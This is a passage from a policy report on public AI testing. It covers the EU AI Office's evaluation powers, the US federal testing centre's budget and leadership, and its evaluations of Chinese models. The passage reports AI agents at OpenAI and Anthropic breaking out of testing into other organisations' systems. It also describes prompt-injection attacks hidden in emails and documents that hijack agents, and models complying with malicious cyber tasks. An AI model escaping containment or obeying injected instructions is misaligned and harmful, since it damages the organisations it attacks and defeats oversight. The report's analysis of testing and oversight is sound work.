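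The facilities would also need different staff and test tasks. People who can measure a spray pattern or the accuracy of a breathing monitor don't necessarily know how to test whether a model can plan a cyberattack. The cyber range that tested Kiwok's heart monitor has some of the right skills, but finding security flaws in a device is different from measuring how well an AI model finds them.

### Products built on large models

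For many high-risk products, the setting matters more than the model's general abilities. The same language model may be harmless when it drafts emails but dangerous when it helps decide which patient a doctor sees first. A developer can't test for every hospital that might use its model, and AISI's cyber tasks don't measure whether nurses will notice a wrong answer. A facility with access to a working hospital can test this without hosting the model.

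Testing needs some cooperation from the model's supplier. Under the amended AI Act, a company that turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one can get documentation, information about known failures, and technical access for testing from the original provider. The provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A separate rule requires suppliers of models and other components used in high-risk systems to agree in writing to provide the information and access that the product's maker needs to comply. These duties are part of the high-risk rules, so companies can't rely on them until December 2027 at the earliest.

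Updates are a harder problem, because the supplier may replace the model during the test. If a trial follows a growing season from March to October, the product may end up using a model that didn't exist when the trial began. TEF-Health doesn't name the model behind Health Force's agents in its accounts of the Coimbra pilot, so a hospital reading them can't tell whether the results apply to the version it would be buying. Facilities could record the exact version, ask the customer to keep it fixed during the test, and repeat a shorter set of checks whenever it changes.

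## The EU AI Office: powers to evaluate large models and a small staff

The EU's testing facilities and sandboxes deal with products, while the European Commission's AI Office is responsible for the general-purpose models inside them. Since 2 August 2026 the Office has had a legal right to evaluate large models. Its powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever its headquarters, as Stan explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). But the unit that would do the evaluations has only about 40 people. AISI is in almost the opposite position, since it has money and skilled staff but depends on companies' goodwill.

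The duties the Office enforces had already applied for a year. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it and publish a summary of its training material. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the risks as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

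### From information requests to recalls

**Article 91** lets the Commission ask a provider for the records that the Act requires providers to keep, and for any other information the Commission needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline. According to the European Commission's *Article 91*, a company remains responsible for incomplete or misleading answers even if its lawyers sent them.

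**Article 92** lets the Office evaluate the model itself, after consulting a board of member states' representatives. The European Commission's *Article 92* gives two grounds:

1. The information gathered under Article 91 is not enough to assess whether the provider complies.
2. The Office wants to investigate a systemic risk at EU level, "in particular" after a formal warning from the Act's scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts.

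Under the first ground, the Office can test a model only after it has asked for documents and found them inadequate. The second ground has no such condition. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the panel's warning as the trigger, but the words "in particular" seem to allow an investigation without a warning.

Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can request risk reduction only where an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk, so if the Office can't carry out evaluations, the Commission can't request risk reduction. A provider can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

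The maximum fine is €15 million or, for companies with worldwide annual turnover above €500 million, 3% of that turnover, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission can fine a company for refusing an information request or refusing access to a model. Before doing so, it has to send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply.

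If the Commission sees an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence of a breach, it can order interim measures before opening proceedings. These can include keeping a model off the market.

### What access means in practice

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets the rules for evaluations. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can ask for much more than the black-box access that many outside testers get, including the model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using it. It can also ask for every level of access that the company gives its own employees.

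This would solve several problems that other public testers face. With the weights, the Office could use methods such as Angell and colleagues' technique for estimating rare failures. The Commission can also set a minimum speed and throughput, so the Office could run a thousand attempts on the developer's machines without waiting for time on a supercomputer. The regulation's articles on access do not specify who pays for the computation. The cost would be small for short tasks but could be significant for runs of a billion tokens.

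The Commission can also require a company to switch off any logging that would record the evaluation. This keeps test tasks private, so the company can't train a later model on them. But if the company can't see what the agents are doing, the Office has to watch them itself, which AISI was not equipped to do in July 2026.

The Commission can use outside experts instead of its own staff to evaluate models. It can appoint members of the scientific panel directly, choose experts from a list drawn up after an open call, or buy the work through EU procurement. When assessing an expert's independence, it must consider shared ownership, staff or resources, and any contracts with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. The company under evaluation can object to an expert who fails the Act's criteria.

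The 12-month rule could be hard to apply in such a small field. METR, for example, has had a non-disclosure agreement with OpenAI and gets free tokens from several developers. The regulation requires the Commission to consider such ties, but they do not automatically disqualify an expert. If the Commission read the rule strictly, it would exclude many of the people who know how to run these tests, but a lenient reading would let companies argue that the expert was too close to a competitor.

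### The staff and the missing testing body

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the evaluation unit had 36 people in late July 2026. Two days later a Commission official gave slightly higher figures, with 38 people in the AI safety team and 34 in the regulation and compliance team, out of 145 staff in the whole Office (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026).

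If the safety team split equally among the five kinds of risk on the Commission's list, each would get fewer than eight people. Some of the team presumably spend their time reading companies' documents and drafting guidance. A team of that size could run a standard set of tests on a few models a year, but it would struggle to design new tasks in biology, cybersecurity and manipulation at the same time.

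The Commission has proposed adding 38 employees in 2027, subject to the EU budget. If they all joined the two enforcement teams, those teams would grow by about half. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the Commission has advertised contract positions in both teams. But when the European Parliament and Council amended the Act in July, the preamble to their regulation called for enough permanent staff with technical expertise. The new article promises the Office "adequate resources" but leaves the amount to the normal budget procedure.

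The scientific panel supports the Office's enforcement work. The Office's lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate, is a professor of computer science at Oxford whose subjects include model testing and evaluation. Part-time advisers can help the Office choose better tests, but someone still has to build the tasks, run them and read the transcripts.

*Article 84* of the Act also requires the European Commission to designate at least one "Union AI testing support structure". This body would do the work that EU law on product checks already gives to shared testing laboratories, and would provide independent technical advice to the Commission and national authorities. The Commission does not appear to have announced a designation by early December 2026.

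A designation might not help much with large models. According to the Act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 84 Union AI Testing Support Structures*, the purpose is to support enforcement for AI systems and reinforce member states' capacities. One of the sector facilities could do that for medical software, but testing a model for dangerous abilities would require a different body or a large new team inside an existing one.

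### The first four months

The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, they were titled "Simple request for information", and providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions. In the amended Act's rules for AI systems, a "simple request" is one that the recipient may decline to answer. Article 91 makes no such distinction for model providers, who have to reply.

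Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative. He takes the requests as a sign that the Office now expects companies to have their documents ready. It has also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers, and for companies that build products on other companies' models.

The Office's next requests concerned incidents in the summer, when AI agents being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems. Both companies gave the Office documents voluntarily, but it judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which relies on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

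Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in October that the Office's requests dealt with security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use models. She did not name the companies. The security questions include whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources said the Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisations in the EU.

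Any fine would come through these investigations, which might not involve a test. The Commission can evaluate a model before, during or without an investigation. There is no public sign so far that it has evaluated any model under Article 92, but it will have met the condition for doing so if it finds the companies' replies insufficient.

### Does the Act cover tests inside a company?

The AI Act exempts research, and the two companies' agents escaped during testing. In October, lawyers argued that this exemption puts such tests outside the Office's powers. Bloomberg's sources disagreed, saying the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment even though they happened during internal research. Uuk reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026) that the New York Times called this a murky area for enforcement because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release.

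The lawyers' argument is strongest for a model that the company has never sold and weaker for one that customers already use, because the provider then has a continuing duty to assess and reduce the model's risks. According to Stan, one of the two OpenAI models in the July break-in was Sol, the company's flagship. If OpenAI was already selling Sol in the EU, it would be hard to describe everything the company did with it as pre-release work. The argument may be stronger for the other model.

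The answer affects more than these two cases. According to Stan's account of the new powers, the Commission can evaluate models before release. If the exemption covers all testing before release, the Office may have to wait until the public has the model. It would then get its results later than AISI, which has often tested models before release with the companies' consent, even though the Office has the stronger legal right.

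Even under a broad reading, the Act might not cover a model that a company keeps out of Europe, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1. The Office could still ask about risks from the company's other models.

A decision to open proceedings would show how the Commission interprets the exemption. The companies could challenge any resulting fine in court, so a final answer may take years.

### Tests of a company's own products

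The July 2026 amendments gave the Office a second testing role, covering finished systems. It alone now supervises an AI system when the same company or group developed both the system and the general-purpose model behind it. It also supervises AI in very large online platforms and search engines, a category that includes ChatGPT since the Commission designated it a very large search engine. National authorities still supervise some areas, such as regulated products, critical infrastructure and law enforcement.

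Some of these systems are high-risk and need an outside check before they go on the market. The Office is responsible for those tests, but the Commission has to entrust the work to notified bodies, which are organisations approved to check products against EU rules. The provider pays the notified body directly.

| Activity | Who does the work | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating a general-purpose model under Article 92 | The Office, or experts appointed by the Commission | Article 92 sets no fee for the provider |
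| Testing a high-risk system built on the provider's own model before sale | A notified body | The provider |
| Investigating such a system and finding a breach | The Office, with outside experts if needed | The Office can reclaim its full costs, including staff |

The fee would not help the Office pay for a cyber evaluation of a new model, because the money goes to the notified bodies. Among the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, the requirement for an outside check currently covers only biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces. Few chatbots or coding agents would be in that group. The high-risk rules for the listed uses also don't apply until December 2027.

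The right to reclaim costs could bring in more money, because it covers the Office's own staff and equipment. But it applies only after the Office finds a breach in an AI system, so it can't fund routine testing. During an investigation, the Office can inspect premises in the EU, question staff and order a company to give access to its system. It can impose daily penalties on a company that refuses.

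The EU has therefore accepted that companies should pay for some tests of their AI systems. It has not applied this principle to evaluations of the underlying models, where the tests can be much more expensive.

### Critics of the Office's pace

Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the same party as Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, says that enforcement is "not on the level" he would like and that the Commission's working methods don't suit such a fast-moving subject. The New York Times also reported that staff and budget constraints had hampered enforcement. In July the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, complained that Europe had stayed silent about the OpenAI break-in.

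That complaint came before the Office could compel answers, and the Office has since demanded them from both companies. Voss's criticism is harder to dismiss, because by December the Office was still assessing replies about incidents from the summer, and OpenAI and Anthropic had both released new models in the meantime.

More staff would speed this up, but would not make the Commission more willing to restrict an American model and risk US retaliation. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under another law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price".

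Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a research and advocacy group, accepts that the Office's resources are limited and told Soares that it should concentrate them on the few companies that develop the most capable models. This is sensible, because a weakness in one of those models could affect far more people than a missing document at a small provider. It also makes the workload more manageable, although each of those companies releases several models a year.

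### Getting the evidence from others

Thirty-eight people can check many more evaluations than they could carry out, and a regulator doesn't have to produce all its evidence itself. California's DMV, for example, relies on test miles and a safety case from the company. The AI Act similarly requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, and the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, provides for external evaluators.

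This works only if the evaluators are competent and free to report what they find. On 15 July 2026, the AI Office and experts from 19 organisations discussed a system for scoring evaluators on both points. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* states that evaluators should know the field they are testing, have the necessary evaluation skills, and be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. The experts suggested changes to the criteria for financial and management independence.

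The proposal is not yet a binding standard. In its report on the workshop, published in October, the Office gave its current views and warned that they may change. The European Commission had said beforehand that the workshop would not cover experts the Commission appoints itself. A company and the Commission could therefore select evaluators under different criteria.

The Office is now looking at embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside an AI company for an extended period with access close to an employee's. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, issued on 27 November, invites proposals for a workshop in January 2027. Its questions include whether evaluators should see internal-only models, training data and incident records; on what grounds a company may redact or delay a report; and whether a regulator should grade the evaluators.

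Publication rights may be the most important of these. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its report on GPT-5.6 Sol. If the Office accepts evidence produced under such terms, it should at least receive the unredacted version, which it could request under Article 91.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the Code, but Meta has not, and X has signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and show that they do in some other way. A small team may find their evidence harder to check because it won't follow a common format.

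Hungary has proposed a more direct approach, putting EU safety teams inside the leading companies. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, mentions the plan but argues that access alone isn't enough, because the companies still decide what counts as a good evaluation. Her example is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which is trained to refuse dangerous requests. When it refused a task in a test of its abilities, OpenAI scored it as having succeeded at the task. This reduces the risk of missing a dangerous ability but may lead OpenAI to report one the model lacks. Martino Lena considers the choice defensible, but OpenAI's report on the model doesn't distinguish it from a purely technical one.

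Such choices can change a result a great deal, as METR's choice of how to score cheating did. Martino Lena proposes that the Office publish a list of the points where such choices arise and require companies to record what they decided at each. The companies would do most of the writing, so the Office could manage this with a small staff. The records would also make companies' results easier to compare, without the Office having to set a single standard for every test.

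Disclosing a company's testing choices does not show that its tests are reliable, and a list of those choices would not have exposed the faulty grader in CORE-Bench. The Office's access powers would let it rerun a sample of a company's tests and read the transcripts, which a small team could realistically do. It could then use the results to decide which companies' evidence to evaluate in full.

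## The US federal testing centre: a wide mandate and a small budget

OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies answering the EU AI Office's questions, are both American. The US government's own testing centre depends on companies' cooperation and has about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story.

The Biden administration set up the centre in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, within NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). IFP, a US think tank, describes the centre's new mandate as more focused on national security and foreign AI. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). President Trump had ordered the executive branch to replace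 the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026).

The executive branch could make these changes alone because no law establishes the centre. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee voted unanimously in June for a bill that would establish it in law.

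### Tasks and partners

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommends more than 90 actions, and over 25 of them name NIST. A slide presentation by NIST (2026) lists these tasks, several of which fall to the centre:

- build and maintain tests for national security risks;
- evaluate leading Chinese models, including for censorship and Communist Party talking points;
- publish guidelines that help federal agencies run their own evaluations;
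- help write security standards for AI data centres;
- develop the science of measuring AI models.

IFP points out that the plan only says what agencies "should" do and does not bind them. The centre can therefore leave a task undone without breaking any law, and Congress does not have to fund it.

By March 2026 the centre had memoranda of understanding with three leading AI developers. These give it privileged access to models before and after release and let it share results with the companies in confidence. They also waive the companies' terms of service, which would normally forbid the centre's staff from trying to break a model's safeguards. The centre has similar memoranda with AISI and with the General Services Administration, which handles federal procurement.

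The centre borrows test tasks and data through research agreements with METR, RAND, Carnegie Mellon University and others. One partner, Scale AI, builds evaluations for governments and businesses. In October 2026 it released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve both harmless and harmful purposes (FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026)). The government chose the subject, experts assembled the questions, and Scale tested about 30 models on them. The best models answered roughly 67% correctly. Models usually answered even when they had identified a question as potentially dangerous.

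DualChem shows how a small centre can get specialist work done elsewhere, but the process was slow. Scale and the centre announced their partnership in February 2025, and their first benchmark appeared 20 months later. At least six versions of leading American models came out in that time.

Other agencies supply expertise that the centre would struggle to hire. The centre chairs a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), whose members include the Departments of Energy, Homeland Security and Defense (which the administration calls the Department of War), the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. Testing whether a model can help someone make a weapon requires people who know how such weapons work, and many of them already work for these agencies and have security clearances.

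### Ten, fifteen or twenty-seven million dollars

Accounts of the centre's budget differ because some include a loan. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the 2026 financial year. That was less than a fifth of the $55 million for NIST's AI work and about half a percent of NIST's $1.85 billion budget, according to a letter to Congress from ARI (2026), an advocacy group, and other organisations. The centre also had a $10 million loan from the federal Technology Modernization Fund, spread over 2025 and 2026. IFP counts half of the loan in each year, which brings its total for 2026 to about $15 million.

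The White House requested $27 million for the centre for 2027: an $11 million base, plus $16 million for faster tests of leading models, evaluations of Chinese models, and assessments of progress in the US and abroad. In May the House Appropriations Committee voted 32 to 28 to approve a $77.3 billion bill for the Commerce and Justice Departments and science agencies. This was $670 million below the 2026 level, with most of the cuts to science, research and economic programmes (Bloomberg Tax's *House Appropriators Approve $77 Billion CJS Spending Bill* (2026)). A committee vote does not itself provide money, and in November, after the new financial year had begun on October 1, the Associated Press still gave the centre's allocation as $10 million a year.

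The House committee's bill to put the centre into law would authorise $20 million a year, but Congress would still have to appropriate it.

The budget gives a rough idea of how many people the centre can employ. IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year, including benefits and overheads. In its cost model, other overheads add 10% to the staff bill, and outside contracts and computing then add 10% and 8% of that larger sum. If P is the staff bill, the total is

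P × 1.10 × 1.18 ≈ 1.3P

On these assumptions, $15 million would pay for about 33 people and $1 million of computing, and $10 million for about 22 people and $700,000 of computing. The actual headcount could be somewhat higher, since administrators cost less than engineers and other agencies can lend staff. Even so, the centre is probably no larger than the 38-person safety team at the EU AI Office, and the US centre's staff also have to write standards and represent the country abroad.

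A million dollars would pay for almost 17,000 of AISI's most expensive cyber runs. A full set of billion-token runs costs about $600,000 per model, so the same money would not quite cover two models. The centre can therefore afford a lot of ordinary testing but would have to be very selective about long runs.

### Three directors in four months

The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. Collin Burns left in April 2026, less than a week after his appointment. The Washington Post's sources said officials had pushed him out because he used to work for Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the administration (Сизов, 2026, *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку*). His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science. He resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). NIST's director,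 Arvind Raman, then took over as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*) and still held both jobs in November.

If the Post's account of Burns is right, it shows how hard it is to hire for such a job. Many of the people who know how to test the largest models have worked for the companies that make them. Some distance from those companies is reasonable for a public tester, but requiring independence from all of them is different from objecting to one because of a political dispute.

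### Testing DeepSeek V4 Pro

The centre's most detailed public results concern Chinese open-weight models. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and published the results on May 1 (CAISI, 2026). Its staff ran the model on rented cloud servers and first reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, to check their set-up.

They used nine benchmarks in five fields. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

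| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (security challenges) | 32 | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 44 | 41 | 60 | 78 |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (abstract puzzles) | 46 | no result | 63 | 79 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 74 | 73 | 79 | 81 |
| FrontierScience (science problems) | 74 | 74 | 72 | 79 |
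| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 90 | 87 | 91 | 96 |
| Three mathematics contests | 96 to 97 | 90 to 93 | 92 to 95 | 96 to 100 |

To combine the scores, the centre used item response theory, a method from school testing. It treats each model as a student with ability θ and each task as a question with difficulty δ. The chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model has an even chance of solving a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty. The centre estimates all the abilities and difficulties together, giving each of the five fields equal weight, and converts the abilities to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. This 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks on which DeepSeek has an even chance.

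The centre concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own figures suggested a gap of only two months. The choice of benchmarks accounts for most of the difference between the two estimates. V4 Pro matches or comes close to Opus 4.6 on the last six benchmarks (counting each mathematics contest separately), and its disadvantage comes almost entirely from the first three.

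One possible reason is that public test questions had leaked into DeepSeek's training data. PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 set are not public, so their questions could not easily have leaked. But the security challenges are public, and DeepSeek did badly on them too. The difficulty of the tasks probably matters as well. A mathematics test on which every model scores above 90% can't show much difference between them. The centre had committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, so it could not have chosen them to make DeepSeek look worse.

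DeepSeek's 32% on the security challenges is the least well supported number in the table, because the centre ran DeepSeek on only some of the 285 tasks and used the statistical model to estimate its results on the rest.

### Token budgets and cost

The centre capped each run at 1 million weighted tokens for PortBench and the security challenges, and at 500,000 for SWE-Bench Verified. Weighted tokens take account of the fact that an agent rereads the record of its work at every step, which costs much less than writing new text. The formula is

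weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

Suppose an agent writes 100,000 tokens and reads 300,000 different ones, but rereads them until its total input reaches 10 million. The run counts as 100,000 + 69,000 + 200,000, or 369,000 weighted tokens. At that rate, a cap of 1 million weighted tokens would allow about 27 million unweighted ones. That is fairly generous compared with most published tests, but below the 50 million that AISI allowed in its cyber experiments. AISI found that a low cap can limit newer models' performance more than older models', so the centre's caps may make GPT-5.5's lead look smaller than it is.

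For the cost comparison, the centre looked for an American model that was neither much worse than DeepSeek nor much more expensive per token. Only GPT-5.4 mini qualified. On tasks that both models solved, DeepSeek was cheaper in five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

| Price per million tokens | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Input, first reading | $1.74 | $0.75 |
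| Input, stored from an earlier step | $0.0145 | $0.075 |
| Output | $3.48 | $4.50 |

DeepSeek charges more than twice as much as GPT-5.4 mini for new input but only about a fifth as much for rereading it, which favours agents with long runs. The imaginary run above would cost about $1.01 with DeepSeek and $1.40 with GPT-5.4 mini. In practice, the two models use different numbers of tokens for the same task, so prices alone don't show which is cheaper.

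These are a customer's costs, but they suggest that the centre needs to spend little on such tests. At DeepSeek's prices, one run of each security challenge and each of the 489 SWE-Bench tasks would cost about $4,000 if every agent used its whole budget. Renting servers may have cost more or less than that. The larger expense must have been paying the people who built PortBench and the security benchmark, set up the model and checked the results.

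### When the weights are available

The centre can also work quickly when it can download a model. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, and the centre finished a 21-page report on it 22 days later. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers safeguards and security as well as ability. It found GLM-5.2 roughly as capable as GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released.

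The centre's staff had built a simulated office to test whether an attacker can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in emails, calendars and documents. None of 31 publicly known attacks worked on GLM-5.2. The staff then used software that repeatedly alters an attack and keeps the versions that work best. Hijacking GLM-5.2 this way took more attempts than hijacking other open-weight models, but fewer than hijacking American ones. Testing with only the known attacks would have made the model look safer than it is.

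The results on misuse also depended on the kind of test. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, but it never refused in ten tasks that required it to develop a working attack on software. Even if a model refused all 30 requests, its true rate of compliance with similar ones could be almost 10%. Anyone who downloads GLM-5.2 can also remove its refusals by retraining or altering it, so these tests measure only how easy it is to misuse the model by prompting.

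The centre needed the developers' help with the American models in the report (Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5) because it tested the models' abilities with their outer safeguards switched off.

In July, AISI and the centre jointly tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3, shortly before the planned release of its weights. Because of the way the model was hosted, they could run only some of their cyber tests, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Their estimate of its overall cyber ability is less certain because it comes from a single benchmark with 41 tasks.

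They also gave Kimi K3 ten attempts at AISI's simulated corporate network, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. It completed the attack once and reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. The joint test let the US centre use an environment that had taken experts a long time to build.

AISI's own estimate of the gap between open and closed models, four to seven months, is slightly smaller than the centre's eight months for DeepSeek, but AISI measured only cyber ability and the centre combined five fields. The gap on AISI's tests had been six to ten months through most of 2025, according to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

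### Executive Order 14409

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, gave the lead on testing cyber abilities to other parts of the government. It puts the Treasury Secretary and the directors of the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in charge of a classified set of benchmarks. The process has roughly these steps:

1. The agencies develop the benchmarks and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
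2. The NSA's director decides whether a particular model meets that threshold.
3. The government asks the developer for access to a covered model for up to 30 days before "trusted partners" get it.
4. The trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure, get early access so that they can prepare their defences.

The NSA's director also decides when the agencies can share their assessments with developers and researchers. Participation is voluntary.

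Thirty days should be enough for a standard evaluation, since the centre took only 22 to produce its much broader report on GLM-5.2. It is less clear how officials would know before the 30 days begin that a new model meets the threshold. They would presumably need earlier access or the developer's own results.

The White House completed the framework for these tests by its August deadline, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). It had still not published the text as of September 10 (CBS News, 2026). There are good reasons to keep the test tasks secret, but those reasons don't apply to the rules on who takes part, how a company becomes a trusted partner, or what happens when a model meets the threshold.

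The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the arrangement because the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It also objects that, without published criteria for trusted partners, nobody can check whether the government chose them fairly. The article proposes outside assessors from federally funded research centres such as MITRE, which already hold security clearances and do not depend on AI companies for money. This would take more time, but it would let someone outside the deciding agencies check the tasks while keeping them secret.

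The framework also covers only hacking. Tests of whether a model can help make a biological weapon or evade human control have to be done outside it, and the centre and its TRAINS partners are still the obvious candidates to run them.

### Did the centre stop publishing?

A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in the centre. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, then wrote to two White House officials about reports that the centre had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on leading models. He argued that publishing findings helps other researchers and alerts American businesses to unsafe Chinese models (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He asked the White House to let the centre work alongside the NSA and publish where possible.

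The centre has published some work since June, although members of Congress asked in August why the reports had stopped and the Associated Press wrote in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. The centre released its GLM-5.2 assessment on July 17 and its Kimi K3 results on July 23. NIST's publications page also lists an assessment of GLM-5.3, a model Z.ai released in mid-August, and two newer documents under the CAISSI name. One covers preparing for incidents during training and testing, and the other is a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks.

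The reports could still be partly right. The assessments published after June are all of Chinese models, with American models included only for comparison. That would be consistent with an order that covered new findings about American models, or with one that the White House later relaxed. There may also have been a pause in the autumn, since the two newer documents could have appeared after the Associated Press story.

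Publishing findings only on Chinese models would make the centre much less useful to the American public, who mostly use American ones. It would also make comparisons between the two countries' models hard to trust. If the centre found equally serious weaknesses in GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2, readers might learn only about the one in GLM-5.2.

### Closer to the White House

The Associated Press also reported in November that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre and pointed instead to the Super Intelligence Force, a body to coordinate federal AI policy that Trump announced around the start of October (CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026)).

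Critics fear that officials could alter or play down the centre's findings to suit the technology industry or the president. Others think the arrangement could give a neglected office more influence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, since a president may listen more closely to an office he controls.

So far there is more evidence for the first concern. The reported limits on publication and Burns's departure both suggest political control over the centre's work. The case that the centre will gain influence rests mainly on what might happen next. The White House did request $27 million, but months before the new reporting line. In July it launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate the repair of software weaknesses. It named the Commerce Department as a participant but not the centre, according to Сизов, citing CNBC.

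A closer relationship would look more like a gain if the centre then published an unfavourable result about a major American model, or if its advice delayed a release. In September Trump asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and the administration has not explained how it will check that they comply. The centre could check compliance, but only if it can report breaches.

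### Limits that more money would not remove

With more money, the centre could run whole benchmarks instead of estimating part of a score, allow longer runs, and hire people to write new tasks. IFP thinks the centre would need at least $84 million a year to do everything in the Action Plan that relates to preparing for advanced AI. In the meantime, partners can fill some of the gaps, as AISI and Scale have in joint work with the centre, but the centre then has to work at their pace.

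Hiring is partly a legal problem. The top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington was about $195,200 in 2025, far below what leading AI companies pay experienced researchers, and the centre needs special authority to pay more. The House bill would also limit how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, proposed removing the limit but withdrew the amendment because he did not yet know the right number.

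Access depends more on law and politics than on money. The centre tests closed American models under voluntary agreements, and a larger budget would not stop a company from ending one. The government can pressure companies in other ways. In June the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that in effect forced Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models from the market, then lifted it by the end of the month. After that, a company is unlikely to refuse a test lightly. But blocking sales is a clumsy way to get access for testing, and the department's leaders, who hold that power, may use it for reasons unrelated to the centre's results.

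Even agreements with a developer do not guarantee access across the government. CISA, which helps defend the country's critical infrastructure, did not have access to Mythos weeks after its release, according to IFP.

The source of any new money also affects the centre's independence. NIST's leaders could fund the centre from their own budget more quickly than Congress could, but they could withdraw the money just as easily, and the centre's acting director also heads NIST. A multi-year appropriation from Congress, together with a legal duty to publish, would make it harder for officials to punish the centre for an unwelcome finding.

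## Testing inside the companies: the July 2026 escape and embedded evaluators

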